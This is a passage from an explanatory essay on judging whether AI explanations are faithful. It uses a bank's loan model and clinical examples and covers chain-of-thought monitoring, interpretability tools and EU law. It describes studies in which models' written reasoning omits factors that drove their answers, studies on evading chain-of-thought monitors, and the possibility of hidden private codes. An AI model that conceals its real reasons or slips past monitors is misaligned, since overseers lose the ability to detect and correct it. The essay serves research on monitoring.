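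The bank's compliance officer wants to know whether postcodes affect decisions, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. The explanation can leave out almost everything else. But even a good test of simulatability could pass an explanation that omits postcodes. Suppose the 40% rule correctly predicts 970 of 1,000 decisions, and the other 30 are people from one postcode whom the model refused despite low repayments. The explanations would score 97%, and all the errors would be the cases the compliance officer is looking for.

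To contest the refusal, the applicant would rely on the explanation and send proof that the old loan is closed, and the model would refuse again. Now suppose the bank adds a sentence saying it also considered the applicant's address, age of account and ten other factors. A test that only checks whether the explanation mentions the postcode, as hint tests do, would pass it, even though the applicant still wouldn't know that the postcode decided the matter.

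A complete and faithful account of the model would help with the last three jobs, if anyone could read it. It would help the loan officer only if the model's reasons were also good. In practice, one job can also turn into another. A loan officer with forty files to review may stop checking bank statements and rely on the model, like a doctor who only skims its argument.

### What a clinical rubric can measure

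Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that faithfulness can't simply be added as another item to medicine's many rubrics for grading written reasoning. In a review revised in October 2026, they compared existing rubrics and benchmarks on six aspects of clinical reasoning, including how well a model summarises the problem, weighs possible diagnoses and expresses uncertainty. None covered all six, and faithfulness had the weakest coverage.

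This is partly because the older rubrics come from medical education. Raters use R-IDEA, for example, to grade how well a doctor writes up their reasoning in an admission note, and they agreed well with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect). But such tools generally depend on the assumption that what people write is a meaningful account of how they reasoned, and agreement among raters is not evidence that this holds for a language model.

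Jiang and colleagues argue that a checklist can verify what a text states but not why the model stated it. A model can give complete and correct reasoning that did not cause its answer, so completeness and correctness together don't establish faithfulness. They recommend a companion study that changes the patient's record or the reasoning and observes what happens to the model's list of possible diagnoses. They add that a changed output doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

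This seems right, and it follows from the fact that a match score depends only on the text, which is also what limits match scores. Jiang and colleagues' account of the evidence is less complete. They identified one study in medicine that removes reasoning to test its effect, by Afolabi and colleagues, but Matton and colleagues had already removed concepts from medical questions, and Bolla and colleagues have run a similar test. Jiang and colleagues describe their review as a map rather than an exhaustive inventory, and one person screened the sources. The gap they identify for free-text reasoning over long patient records still seems to exist.

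They also want completeness and correctness scored separately, which matters for anyone checking a single decision. In a study they cite by Ismail and colleagues, models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria in clinical scenarios but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-critical ones. A plain average can hide such failures. A triage note that satisfies nine items out of ten but leaves out that the patient needs emergency care scores 90%. Jiang and colleagues propose capping the total score when a note misses a safety-critical item.

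### Monitorability

Some AI safety researchers do a job much like the compliance officer's: they read a model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. They often ask whether the reasoning is monitorable. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives the usual definition of monitorability, "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions", as quoted in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). The monitor may be a person or another model.

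In 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, still listed how to measure this as an open question. OpenAI's later evaluations give one answer. As *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes them, the monitor reads the chain of thought and some context about the task, but not the final answer, and has to predict one of three things:

| Type of evaluation | What the monitor predicts | How the tester knows the truth |
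|---|---|---|
| Influence | Whether something added to the input affected the response | Runs the question with and without the addition |
| Process | Which steps the model took, such as the theorems it applied | Knows which steps the task needs |
| Outcome | A property of the final response, such as claiming to have finished a task when information was missing | Has a separate grader label the final answer |

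A chain of thought can be very incomplete and still be monitorable. Suppose the loan model writes, "The repayments look affordable, but this district has many defaults, so refuse." It omits how the model estimated affordability, which records it used and how it weighed them. The text is enough for a monitor checking whether the postcode influenced the decision, but it would not help one checking whether the model relied on an outdated record. Monitorability is therefore always relative to some property, whereas the disclosure condition of Barez and colleagues requires a chain to reveal every critical cause.

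A monitor may not need an admission. If a model mentions the district only when the district affects its decision, the monitor can learn to treat the mention as a warning. The applicant, who reads only one explanation, couldn't learn this pattern.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) comes closer to grading the text alone. It scores legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the output), and explicitly separates both from faithfulness. A tidy derivation of the 44% would be legible and would seem to cover everything needed to refuse the loan, even if it never mentioned the postcode. The measure can detect garbled or missing reasoning, but the compliance officer needs the influence test.

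The influence score compares how often the reasoning names a factor with how often, at a minimum, the factor must have mattered. Bürger and colleagues calculate it in two steps:

- R = (rate of the answer with the factor − rate without it) / rate with the factor
- Score = share of those answers whose reasoning names the factor as an influence / R, up to a maximum of 1

If the first difference is negative, R counts as zero, and the researchers calculate a score only if the difference is large enough. Suppose the model refuses an application in 60% of runs with the postcode in the file and in 45% with it removed. R is then 15/60 = 0.25, so the postcode mattered in at least a quarter of the refusals. If the reasoning gives the postcode as a reason in only 5% of the refusals, the score is 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The calculation shows that the reasoning mentions the postcode too rarely, but not which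 refusals depended on it.

Bürger and colleagues used this score to test a claim from *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). In that paper, Emmons and colleagues argued that reasoning hides influences mainly when the model didn't need to write it. Reasoning should therefore be monitorable on hard problems, which the model can't answer without working through the steps.

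The strongest evidence against this comes from a medical task in which a model chooses among ten thyroid conditions using 22 details about the patient. The researchers kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without written reasoning, and where removing one detail lowered its success rate by more than 8 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers in such cases on average, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. In its written reasoning, the model almost never gave either detail as a reason for its diagnosis.

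They then tested whether the detail had affected the answer without changing the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the detail, cut it off where the model had settled on an answer, and added the detail to the prompt. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so the detail seems to have influenced the answer mostly through the reasoning. When the model knew the patient's sex, it wrote different steps but didn't cite sex as a reason for them.

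The 19% and 24% apply only to cases the researchers selected because the detail had a sizeable effect, so they don't describe thyroid diagnoses in general. The influence isn't necessarily improper either, since sex can be medically relevant. The largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest systems have. But the result shows that even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, a reader may not be able to find a particular influence in it.

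Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get full marks on this score by naming every detail as influential. The bank's list of thirteen factors would do well, so a compliance officer would also need to count false alarms. Korbak and colleagues point out that we can't tell from accuracy alone whether monitoring will prevent harm. For example, a monitor that catches most refusals based on postcodes helps applicants only if someone then reopens their cases.

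### Translating internal activity

Humans cannot write a reference for some explanations. Researchers have built tools that translate a model's internal activity into English. While the model reads the loan file, for example, a tool might output "the applicant lives in a poor district". No annotator can write the correct translation, because nobody knows in advance what the activity represents. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that such translation is proving tractable and that monitors based on it already run in production. Lindsey's team does not yet consider the translation reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

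Without references, researchers have to validate a translation of a model's internal state by what they can do with it. One option is to rebuild the state from the text. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If the compressed form is a sentence, researchers can measure how closely the reconstruction matches the original. A poor match suggests that the sentence left something out.

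A good reconstruction proves less. The two halves of the network could develop a private code in which odd word choices carry information that no reader would notice. Rebuilding the state from a paraphrase would help detect such a code, much as paraphrasing does for a chain of thought. Even a description that accurately reports what the state contains may be wrong about the state's role, as Šekrst and Geld object. The model has to process the postcode because it is in the file, so a translation that mentions the district doesn't show that the district affected the decision.

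Another check is to train a model to have a hidden habit, such as refusing applicants from one district, and see whether the tool finds it. This check has a known answer, but success with planted habits is weak evidence that a tool will find natural ones, as Karvonen and colleagues' results on real conversations suggest.

A fair test also needs to compare the tool with an observer who has read the same text but not the translation. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that the tool is only making sensible guesses from the text. For example, if a bank file mentions the postcode, any reader could guess that the district might matter.

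The most direct check is to suppress the part of the internal state that the translation describes. If the translation refers to a poor district, a researcher can suppress the corresponding part and see whether the model still refuses. If the decision changes, and suppressing other parts of similar size doesn't change it, the translation probably refers to a cause of the decision. Like intervention tests for written reasoning, this test has problems with redundancy and unnatural inputs.

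*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, makes a general recommendation that interpretability researchers ground their work in proxy tasks they can test on current models. For the loan model, the proxy task could be finding which of several known factors changed a decision. Passing this test would justify some trust in a tool for that job, but the tool might still be poor at finding factors that nobody thought to include.

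### What EU law asks of an explanation

Three articles of the EU AI Act are relevant to these jobs. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that deployers, the organisations using them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect malfunctions, interpret its output and override it. Article 86 gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's "main elements".

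The dates changed in July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
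| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and did not postpone Article 86. However, the Omnibus did postpone Article 6, which classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can rely on Article 86 before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

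Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this covers Article 86 as well, so a bank that keeps an old system unchanged might avoid the duty to give our applicant an explanation for years. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The high-risk requirements for cars will arrive gradually through future technical rules for motor vehicles, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

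The requirements in Articles 13 and 14 are closest to what the manager needs, which is to predict the system's behaviour. Recital 72, which explains the purpose of the transparency rules, refers to deployers understanding how a system works. But neither article requires a system to give a reason for each answer, or mentions whether such a reason must be faithful. Test results and a clear account of known failures might satisfy the articles better than a fluent explanation. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An explanation that sounds right regardless of how the model decided could make that bias worse.

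Article 86 is about explanations for the applicant, but its wording is ambiguous. It concerns the main elements of the decision, which the bank makes, not the model. If the loan officer had checked the ratio, confirmed it was 44%, and would have refused the loan for that reason anyway, the ratio would be a main element even if the model had relied on the postcode. If the officer accepted the recommendation without checking it, the main elements are whatever factors produced the model's recommendation. On this reading, the law requires an explanation to be faithful to the model to the extent that the model determined the decision. It also requires the bank to be truthful about how much the officer relied on the model.

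The purpose of the right supports a demanding reading. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Decoded*, describes the explanation as a foundation for exercising one's rights, and the consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that it must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. BEUC campaigned for the right, so its view isn't a neutral guide to how courts will rule. But an applicant who disputes the 44% and loses again because of the postcode clearly hasn't been able to challenge the decision effectively.

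Data protection law already has clearer wording. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a credit-scoring dispute involving Dun & Bradstreet. According to the passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" seems to rule out giving a good reason that played no part in the decision. The ruling still leaves room for argument about how detailed the explanation must be, because a bank might describe the general principles of its scoring without revealing what decided a particular case.

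Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by a fully automated system may have to use data protection law instead. Neither law sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A match with a reference explanation would be poor evidence of compliance with either, since a bank could write its references from its lending policy without examining the model.

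### Should overseers rely on explanations at all?

Some researchers think overseers should focus on whether an output is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they make the AI's answer easier to verify. For the loan, a link to the applicant's current bank statements might be more useful than any account of the model's reasoning.

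Experiments on human decisions give this view some support. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people work with an AI system to judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not improve the joint results. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

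A randomised study with 457 clinicians found a slightly better result for explanations when the model was good. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed the clinicians descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some also saw predictions from an AI model, with or without a heat map of the image regions behind them. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate:

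| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps could have alerted clinicians to the biased models, but they recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that difference could be due to chance. Telling people what a model used is evidently not enough if they don't recognise it as a problem. But heat maps are hard to read, and a sentence such as "I predicted pneumonia because the patient is over 80" might have worked better.

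The case against explanations is strongest for the loan officer, who can check the repayments directly. It is also strong for the compliance officer, because swapping postcodes in past applications and rerunning the model gives better evidence of discrimination than anything the model writes about itself. The manager can also learn a lot from a record of past decisions, though the gains Mayne and colleagues found suggest explanations can add something.

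Output checks also have limits. A triage nurse can't wait to learn whether the patient had a heart attack, and a passenger can't inspect a planned path in the second before the car follows it. Testing for an influence also requires someone to suspect it, and an explanation or a translated internal state may prompt that suspicion. If the model mentions the district even once, for example, the compliance officer knows to swap the district and see whether the output changes.

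Contesting a decision is the hardest job to do without an explanation. The bank can rerun its model on thousands of altered applications, but the applicant has no access to the model and depends on the bank to report which factors changed the result.
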